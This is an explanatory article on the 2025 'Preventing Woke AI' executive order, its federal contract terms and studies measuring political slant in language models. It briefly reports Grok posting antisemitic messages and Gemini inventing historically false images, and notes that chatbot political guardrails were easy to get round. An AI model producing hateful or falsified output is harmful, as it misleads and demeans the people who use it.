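# The "Preventing Woke AI" order and its effect on AI bias-mitigation and fairness work

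## What does the order require, and how has it been written into contracts?

President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a word that critics use for progressive attitudes to race and gender. The order allows US federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) whose developers built them to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. LLMs are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language. The order has no direct force over companies, so it reaches developers only through federal contracts. Much of its practical meaning therefore comes from later documents, chiefly a December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and an October 2026 contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing.

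People in this dispute use "bias" to mean both unfairness to groups of people and political slant. Bias mitigation usually refers to work on the first. Developers test an AI system, and change it where necessary, so that it does not treat or portray people worse because of race, sex or similar traits. A typical test gives a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the scores. Political slant is a tendency to favour one side of a political dispute, as when a model argues for a carbon tax when asked but hedges when asked to argue against one. A model can have either fault without the other, but they overlap when the portrayal of groups is itself a political question, such as whether pictures of surgeons should mirror the present workforce or show a wider mix of people.

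One episode behind the order occurred in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of historical figures and received some of the wrong race or sex, including popes and American Founding Fathers. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. A measure against one kind of bias had produced false pictures, which many conservatives took as proof of political slant.

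In his order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump does not name Gemini but describes "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. He also describes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races, and one that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, but the order covers only models that generate language.

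### The text of the order

Most of the order's statement of purpose concerns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump calls one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI models. He says DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and discrimination based on race or sex. He also counts the incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

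The items on this list differ in kind. Hardly anyone defends a model that distorts facts, and developers already use bias mitigation to try to catch discrimination by race or sex. But researchers use the ideas of unconscious bias and systemic racism to explain why a model that learns from human writing and past decisions may reproduce unequal treatment. A developer who tests a model for that reason is arguably "incorporating" those concepts, and the order doesn't specify whether such testing counts. However, the list appears in the order's statement of purpose, while the agencies' duties come later and are worded more narrowly.

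Those duties rest on two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires an LLM to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires an LLM to be a nonpartisan tool that does not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

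The exception is wide. A model may make the best case for affirmative action if a civil servant asks for it, and a developer may keep its own ideological judgment in the model if users can readily find it. The order instructs OMB to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing material such as evaluations, specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it). On this reading, the neutrality principle is largely a disclosure rule. The word "intentionally" narrows the principle further, because a slant that a model picks up from its training text without anyone planning it does not obviously breach the ban on encoding judgments.

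The order requires every federal contract for an LLM that an agency enters after OMB's guidance to mandate compliance with the principles. If the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance, after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the decommissioning costs, meaning the costs of taking the system out of service. The order neither defines nor caps these costs. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. The order gives private parties no right to enforce it in court. Trump also writes that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market.

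### The OMB memo

Trump gave OMB 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write the guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed it as Memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December, three weeks late. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), applies the principles to any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency deploys or modifies it, and to LLMs inside other software products. Many agencies buy through resellers, who know less about a model than its developer does, and the memo allows agencies to take that into account.

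The memo does not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. It also does not cover agencies' rules for private uses of AI, their assessments of an AI product whose provider is the target of an enforcement action, their work on general standards for testing AI, or a contractor's incidental use of AI for administrative purposes. Agencies need only have due diligence procedures for models under a free, open-source licence. They should apply the guidance to image and voice generators "where practicable", so the type of product that caused the Gemini episode faces a looser standard than a chatbot does.

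For every LLM purchase an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card (a system card is a developer's published document on how it trained and tested a model and made it safer);
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a channel through which users can complain about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

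Large developers already publish most of this, and nothing on the list requires a vendor to run a new test or change a model.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the system, may request a second layer of disclosure. This can include the system prompt, the types of output that safety filters block, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's laws. The agency can also ask about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to guard against "incidents of bias in generated output". It can request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.

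Vought treats bias testing as evidence in a vendor's favour, and nothing in the memo forbids it. But he never defines "bias", and his one example of a test, pairs of prompts on politically oriented topics, concerns political slant. A vendor could submit tests for racial or gender bias under the same heading, but without any assurance that the agency wants them.

Vought advises agencies to mark the relevant requests as "material to eligibility and payment", so that a vendor's failure to meet them can justify ending the contract for default. He ties termination to a vendor's refusal to correct identified noncompliance, so a single bad answer from a chatbot would not be enough.

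Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures to comply and to set up a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. They should amend existing LLM contracts where practicable, and do so before exercising any option to extend them. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

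### The GSA clause from draft to policy

GSA negotiates standing contracts, known as the Multiple Award Schedule, that other agencies use to order goods and services, so a clause in those contracts can reach many vendors at once. On 6 March 2026, five days before Vought's deadline, GSA released a draft of such a clause, 552.239-7001.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) dealt mostly with the ownership and security of government data. Its final pages applied the Unbiased AI Principles to AI systems in general, whereas the order had covered LLMs. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor it chose, without having to reveal its methods. It could suspend use of the system until the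 contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminated the contract for cause, the contractor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", with no stated limit.

The same draft required contractors to keep improving how they detect and mitigate bias, and to notify the government within seven days of finding that a change had materially increased it. GSA defined neither "bias" nor "unsolicited ideological content". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that officials might treat companies' programmes for testing demographic bias as prohibited ideological content. The draft's wording did not require that interpretation, but it gave contractors little to cite against it.

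On 17 June, GSA opened a second draft to comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), a notice in the government's official journal. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found it milder than the March version on most matters but stricter on the principles. GSA had removed "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. It had also listed the ways a developer might introduce dogma, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and system prompts, all of which are also ordinary tools of bias mitigation. In exchange, the draft would protect contractors by requiring GSA to disclose its benchmarks if it relied on biased outputs to take action against them, and by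 requiring the contracting officer to cap decommissioning costs at a percentage of the contract's value.

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Four civil liberties and technology policy groups also objected and asked GSA to remove the principles altogether, according to EPIC (2026), one of the four.

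GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that operates as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data passes through the model. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause does not apply to LLMs that a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

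On the principles GSA retreated a long way. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure an LLM for factual answers, with priority for "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments has gone. GSA also limited a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. The neutrality requirement had by then passed through five versions:

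| Text | Wording on neutrality | Duty on the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Agencies may buy only LLMs that comply |
| Vought, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Agencies must write compliance into contracts |
| GSA, March 2026 draft | "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance |
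| June 2026 draft, as Pullin and colleagues describe it | "ideological dogma" in general | Must "ensure" compliance |
| Final clause, as Will quotes it | No neutrality requirement | "reasonable efforts" at factual answers |

The omission of DEI from Vought's memo probably matters less than it seems, because the memo implements the order, and officials can still consult the order, where DEI is the only example of a dogma. GSA's March draft made a less visible but more consequential change. It copied the ban on encoding ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily see. Under the draft, a contractor could have disclosed all such judgments and still been in breach.

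Some of the neutrality requirement survives indirectly in the final clause. The government keeps its right to test LLMs for "unsolicited ideological content", which is still undefined. It may also now suspend use of an LLM "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. A contractor is thus less likely to owe money over an alleged slant, but an official who dislikes a model's answers can stop using it with less explanation. Will (2026) also reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still hand over, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", a phrase the clause no longer spells out.

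The clause is also hard to reconcile with the order, which still directs agencies to put both principles into every LLM contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's options were limited while the order stands, and that the cuts reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". An agency that wants to follow the order exactly may have to add its own terms.

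### Terms from the Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Department of Energy had already written its own terms in May 2026. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), shares the OMB memo's title and contains a ready-made clause for purchases in which AI is a predominant function. The clause, which does not mention DEI, prohibits an AI system's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any political party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

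Its testing provisions go beyond the OMB memo. Solicitations should require every vendor to submit a plan for bias testing and mitigation. The contractor must then run and periodically update evaluations that can detect "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", and must correct material bias at its own expense. It must also verify each year that the system still complies, and keep records of "bias and fairness testing" for the department to inspect. If a contractor fails to cure a breach, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or terminate the contract.

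A vendor to this department that dropped its tests for racial or gender bias to look less "woke" would therefore risk breaching a clause that officials wrote to carry out the order. But the letter does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, and other agencies do not have to copy it.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for new procedures. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees contracting policy, with three templates. The office that needs the LLM uses one to select the disclosures it wants. Another gives standard language for telling bidders which documents to submit, and the third gives wording for the contract. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives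 is mandatory, but he let the military services and defence agencies adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, so two vendors selling similar models to the Pentagon could have rather different obligations.

### Enforcement by late 2026

GSA planned to add its clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through a contract update on 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is unconfirmed whether the update went out that day. The clause had applied to new contracts since 19 October, and contracting officers could choose to add it to existing ones.

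It is harder to establish whether any agency has refused or ended a contract under the order. Will and Harper mention no such case in their October reports on the new terms, but neither set out to look for one. An early termination would be unlikely, because an agency must first have a contract that contains the terms, then find noncompliance, and then wait for the vendor to miss the deadline for correcting it. An agency that quietly favored one bidder over another because of a model's perceived politics would leave much less evidence.

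In early 2026 the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but this was not enforcement of the "Preventing Woke AI" order. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the dispute reportedly began with a Pentagon ultimatum that Anthropic allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, not the political slant of its answers. By 27 October GSA had expanded a purchasing agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that the expanded agreement would give agencies 40% off usage-based prices for Claude.

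## Why do critics expect less fairness work, and how do supporters answer?

The order doesn't forbid bias mitigation, so critics mainly predict a chilling effect, in which companies give up lawful work because they fear a penalty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this prediction in August 2025, arguing that lucrative government contracts can push companies to add features, or biases, that they otherwise wouldn't, and that these "often roll down to the user". It said developers would have to undo their efforts to reduce racial and gender bias, and that the 60% of Americans who, by its figure, get information from LLMs would receive worse answers.

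Fairness work would decline as critics expect only if developers found the order too vague to know what it permits and feared losing federal contracts enough to be cautious. They would also have to sell the same model to the government and to other customers, and see bias mitigation as the risky work they should cut.

### Vague terms

On the day Trump signed the order, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). CDT published two papers on the order on 8 August 2025. In *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*, Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande argued that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality in technical terms. In *What to Watch for in Implementation of the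 "Woke AI" Executive Order*, Becca Branum and Quinn Anex-Ries argued that demanding unbiased tools contradicts singling out particular viewpoints as unwelcome. CDT repeated both arguments against GSA's first draft clause in *Request for Comment* (2026), a joint letter with EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC.

Critics go a little too far when they call the order contradictory, because a model that favoured no ideology would not favour DEI either. But the order names only left-leaning ideas, as CDT's Samir Jain noted in an article that Jewish World Review carried, so officials are likely to look hardest for those.

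In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), six groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that under dictionary definitions, the draft clause's ban on "ideological" or "partisan" judgments would cover Trump's own "America First" platform, along with free speech and equality before the law. Officials are unlikely to read the ban so literally, but then they have to decide for themselves what it means. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said the ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration", according to Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025).

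A Missouri case suggests how an official might use such power. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) recounts that the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey was not acting under the order, but he treated an unflattering answer to a request for an opinion as a sign that the chatbots disregarded objective facts.

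GSA addressed part of the complaint in later drafts. In August 2026 EPIC, CDT, EFF and Upturn called the second draft substantially better, partly because GSA had stopped requiring systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". They still objected that the government could test for principles it had not defined. After GSA removed most of the principles from the final clause, Anex-Ries told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the "scaled-back version will have significantly fewer harmful effects". He thought an official could still use the remaining wording on accuracy to pressure a vendor, but with less latitude than before. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, welcomed government testing for bias but worried that "unsolicited ideological content", which appears in the same sentence, could become a pretext for rejecting vendors.

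The complaint about vagueness is therefore weaker against GSA's clause than it was in March 2026. It still applies to the order itself, which Trump has not amended.

### Fear of losing a contract

Supporters and critics largely agree that federal contracts give the government influence over developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told senators in September 2025 that most LLM developers were eager to supply the government, "so I think we have a lot of leverage here" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*). Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, made the same point as a criticism in letters to AI companies, writing that many of them had federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars and so had "significant financial incentives" not to upset the administration (Markey, 2025).

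It is harder to say how much money depends on a chatbot's neutrality, because many large contracts are for cloud computing and other services. The Pentagon had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). That is a small sum for Google, but a young company might value the endorsement as much as the revenue. Brookings expected smaller developers to suffer most because they are least able to bear the legal risk.

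The contract terms are fairly mild. A vendor gets time to fix a problem, and GSA's final clause caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs. But vendors also watch how the administration behaves. In their April letter, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC noted that nearly a dozen agencies quickly stopped using Claude after Trump told them to. That dispute was not about "woke" answers, but it showed other developers how suddenly they could lose federal business.

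### One model for every customer

EFF's claim that features "roll down" to ordinary users depends on companies changing their main product rather than maintaining a second version. Some observers expected separate versions instead. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told NPR that companies might release "anti-woke" chatbots with fewer safeguards to win federal business. A former federal AI official told Government Executive that agencies might use one class of models and the public another. On a Lawfare podcast, the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein agreed that a company could sell models with different politics to different customers, and that the order covers only the model it offers the government.

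The cost of a separate version depends on where in the system the developer did its bias mitigation. Out of Control's *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a series of posts by a policy writer who shares the worry about "woke" models, rates each stage of building an AI system by how easily someone could slant it and how easily the developer could undo the slant. System prompts and output filters are easy to slant and easy to change back. Fine-tuning is also easy to slant but takes longer to redo, and changing the selection of training data means paying for a new round of training. The writer calls the ratings "vibe-based", but the costs do rise in roughly that order.

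A company could therefore give an agency its own system prompt at little expense and leave the public product unchanged. Other customers are at greater risk if the company reduces racial or gender bias through fine-tuning or its choice of data, because it would then have to maintain two models to keep the public product unchanged. GSA's June draft listed both methods as ways a developer might introduce dogma, which gave vendors a reason to be careful with them. GSA has since dropped that ban.

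Federal terms can also spread without a shared model. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, expected state and local governments to follow federal purchasing. In *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (2025), she warned that institutions may censor themselves in ways the public never sees. Such self-censorship would be a real effect, but very hard to document.

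### From caution to less bias mitigation

A cautious developer could add tests for political slant and leave its bias mitigation unchanged, but critics expect it to cut that work because the order uses the vocabulary of fairness research to describe a fault. Stewart Gloster argues that Trump treats inclusion as inaccuracy and mistakes acknowledging bias for ideological distortion. In *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train*, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that whatever the administration dislikes ends up in a "pejorative pile of woke".

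Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was more concerned about safeguards against slurs and hate speech. Ringer told NPR that most of the "woke" answers conservatives cite are refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages after the company instructed it not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Ringer blamed such episodes on disabled safeguards and poor control of data.

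Civil rights groups also argued that the order seems to discourage work that the law may require. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its partners noted that, to comply with anti-discrimination law, a contractor may have to examine how a model treats race, sex, and traits that stand in for them. They also objected that GSA's March draft gave contractors a reason to remove protections. It required them to disclose whether they had configured a system to meet rules from outside the federal government, such as the European Union's AI Act, and a contractor could avoid that disclosure by removing the protections added to meet those rules.

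Some of the pressure critics describe comes from the White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order. The plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to DEI from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Venkatasubramanian warned that the new policies might have a chilling effect on how agencies evaluate AI and manage its risks. If an agency stops asking about racial bias, its vendors have less reason to test for it, even if its contracts don't discourage such testing.

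The documents that implement the order, however, give companies little reason to cut back on fairness work. Vought's memo lets agencies request bias evaluations, and the Energy Department requires its vendors to test for demographic bias. A company that dropped such tests to please officials would be acting on a guess that contradicts much of what those officials have written.

EFF goes further and denies that accuracy and bias mitigation conflict. It cites findings that an image generator showed men in over 90% of its pictures of judges, although 34% of real judges are women, and that LLMs recommend less prestigious jobs for people of colour. Biased models make more mistakes, so reducing their bias makes them more accurate. This is a good argument, and it suggests that much bias mitigation would satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle. But in the judges example, EFF measures accuracy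 against the real share of women, and by that standard a generator that showed equal numbers of men and women would also be wrong.

### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that the government, like any buyer, may insist on accuracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protecting the reliability of information that agencies give the public. A senior official told reporters that the government would use contracts to ask vendors not to sacrifice truthfulness "due to an ideological bias".

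Supporters can also point to the Gemini episode, in which debiasing falsified facts. Even Stewart Gloster called the historical images "a real design failure", though one that Google could find and fix. The fact sheet's other example, about "misgendering" and a nuclear apocalypse, is weaker evidence because it involves an absurd moral judgment, not a false statement of fact. AI scholars told NPR there was no proof that any major developer had deliberately designed its chatbot to give liberal answers.

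David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser, had both made episodes like Gemini's a focus of their work. According to Axios, Sacks said that of the ideologies the order targets, "really DEI is the main one". His remark makes the policy sound narrower than a general demand for accuracy.

A writer who helped Sacks define "woke AI" gave the fullest conservative defence of the order in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The writer argues that every AI company has to choose values for its models. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" that draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the order, the writer says, companies remain free to choose any values they like, but the government will decline to buy models that are not neutral.

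This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the order dictates what companies may build, and it fits Trump's statement in the order that government should hesitate to regulate private-market models. But the same writer predicts that federal contracting will "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence" and credits Trump with turning the technology away from "woke". Supporters can hardly say that the order affects only federal purchases while also praising it for changing the industry. The writer and EFF agree that federal contracts influence the wider industry, but disagree about whether that influence is welcome.

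The argument from disclosure is stronger. Out of Control describes hidden instructions as probably the easiest effective way to shape a model's answers. They are also easy to check, because developers write them in plain English. If vendors disclose them, an agency can catch a Gemini-style instruction without first deciding what neutrality means. OMB's memo moved toward this approach.

Disclosure works less well for fine-tuning, because outsiders learn little unless the company publishes the guidelines it trained on. It may also make a nervous vendor more cautious, since a hostile official would look for a detailed account of its work on racial bias. Not all market-oriented groups support the order. R Street's *Trump’s woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* praises the Action Plan's light regulation but warns that this order risks government overreach.

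### A test case: identical CVs

Suppose a developer gives its model the same CV twice, once under the name Emily Clark and once under Lakisha Brown. The model gives Clark a score of 80 and Brown a score of 72. The developer repeats the test with thousands of pairs and finds that the gap persists. It then fine-tunes the model on pairs with equal scores until the gap disappears.

A critic can imagine an official objecting that the developer changed the model's outputs because it believed the model had absorbed unconscious bias or systemic racism from human writing. The order lists the incorporation of both concepts as part of DEI. Brookings asked whether the government would now consider developers who do such work too "woke" and exclude them. A supporter can reply that the same list includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which is what the uncorrected model was doing. A supporter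 can also argue that a name doesn't indicate an applicant's ability, so the eight-point gap was simply an error.

The order's wording favours the supporter's reading. The correction makes the model more accurate and gives neither applicant an advantage. An official could insist that "names should not count" is an ideological judgment, but federal employment law rests on much the same judgment. Even then, the developer could describe the correction in its system card and argue that users can readily see it. The developer also doesn't need a theory of unconscious bias, because the test shows the gap whatever caused it.

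Suppose a developer secretly instructs an image generator to vary the race and sex of everyone it depicts, and a user asks for a picture of medieval popes. The result would breach both principles, because it is historically false and the user neither requested the change nor could see the instruction. Publishing the instruction might satisfy the neutrality principle, but the picture would still be historically false. There would be no breach if the user had asked for an imaginary line of popes from every continent. The main uncertainty is whether the principles apply to image generators at all.

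The order's wording doesn't settle some cases between these. Suppose the model now ignores names but marks down applicants with career gaps, which more women than men have. This is a possible case of disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Unlike a name, a career gap might give an employer relevant information about the applicant. If the developer reduces its weight, officials may disagree about whether this removes an irrelevant penalty or manipulates the model in favour of women. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its partners noted that Congress has written disparate impact analysis into law, but the terms "objectivity" and "ideological dogma" don't settle how a developer should respond to what the analysis finds. The better test would be whether career gaps predict job performance, and the order doesn't mention such evidence. A chilling effect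 is therefore more likely here than in the test with names.

### The response of congressional Democrats

On the day of the signing, Markey sent letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. He called the order unconstitutional and urged them to fight it rather than "cave". He asked no questions and set no deadline, and none of the six companies appears to have replied publicly.

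Markey and other Democrats also accused the administration of applying its standard selectively, citing Grok as their main example. At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Kratsios to promise that agencies would not use AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. Kratsios committed only to "truth-seeking and accurate" models, but agreed that the outputs Rosen described were neither, according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. A coalition of civil society groups had similarly argued to OMB that the purchase of Grok violated the order, as one member recounted in Lawfare. Kratsios's answer gave their argument some support in principle, though he did not say that Grok had breached the order.

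In a letter that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI (Office of Sen. Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). Senator Gary Peters later raised GSA's deal for Grok with Edward Forst, the nominee to lead the agency. FedScoop (2025) reported that Forst had taken no part in the decision but signalled he was open to examining it.

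No Democrat appears to have introduced a bill to repeal the order. The GUARDRAILS Act, a Democratic bill from March 2026, would repeal a different order on national AI policy, according to AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards*. When Democrats asked Trump in February 2026 for information on his orders against diversity programmes, they named four other orders but not this one (Office of Rep. Pressley, *Congressional Letter to Trump on Anti DEIA Executive Orders*, 2026).

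Republicans proposed writing the order into law, which would stop a later president from simply revoking it. Representative Jimmy Patronis introduced the bill, *H.R. 4873*, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 August 2025. According to Mid Bay News, he said that AI designers should remove "Leftwing biases" or leave federal contracting. By June 2026, the bill had five Republican cosponsors and no Democratic ones, and AIP's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* listed no action on it after its introduction.

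## Can political bias be measured, and what have AI companies changed?

Researchers have measured political bias in language models by giving them political questionnaires, asking members of the public to rate their answers, and comparing how they handle matching requests from opposite sides. CDT's objection that nobody can measure ideological neutrality is therefore too strong. Most of this work finds that leading models lean left by American standards. But the methods measure different things, and a model can look slanted on one test and balanced on another, so an agency's choice of test could decide whether a vendor passes.

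### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test. Respondents agree or disagree with a list of propositions, and their answers place them on a left-right economic scale and a social scale. The test is cheap and easy to repeat on each new model. However, people rarely ask chatbots to choose from fixed answers, and small changes in how a tester asks the questions can change the result.

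*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested 11 models with 30 variations of the prompt, drawing on two international surveys of people's values. Models trained to follow instructions leaned considerably to the left. But the Political Compass test exaggerated the lean of some models, the wording of the prompt significantly affected the scores, and restricting a model to fixed answers made its output unpredictable.

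A questionnaire score is also a poor guide to how a model performs other tasks. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. It is hard to say which side these errors favour, but they would matter to an agency that used a model to sort press coverage.

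Questionnaires are more useful for tracking change over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. Most had guardrails to keep them out of politics, but these were easy to get round, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Ratings by the public

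Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of AI models' answers. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed people pairs of answers without naming the models and asked about the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people.

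*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. On average, raters' scores for Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

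The most persuasive part of the study is that raters from both parties saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, it might have reflected their own politics. Raters can also notice what an answer leaves out. One of Alibaba's models wrote that the US should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw that answer as left-leaning, though it may not have contained anything false.

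The method cannot show whether an answer is true. Hall acknowledged that users may see a false answer as neutral, or a correct one as slanted. Surveys this large are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and raters found the resulting answers less slanted and of higher quality. Vendors may therefore be able to reduce perceived slant for federal customers with just a separate system prompt, the cheapest change they can make.

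### Matching requests from opposite sides

In a paired-prompt test, a tester might ask a model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, then for the Republicans', and compare the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, in tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

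Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on that measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treated these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 only 66%. The models acknowledged the other side much less often. Opus 4.1 did so the most, in 46% of its answers.

A Claude model graded both Claude and its competitors, which could have biased the results. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

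A bigger problem is that Anthropic tested Claude with its own system prompt, which it had just revised to ask for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so the small gap between Claude and GPT-5 is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

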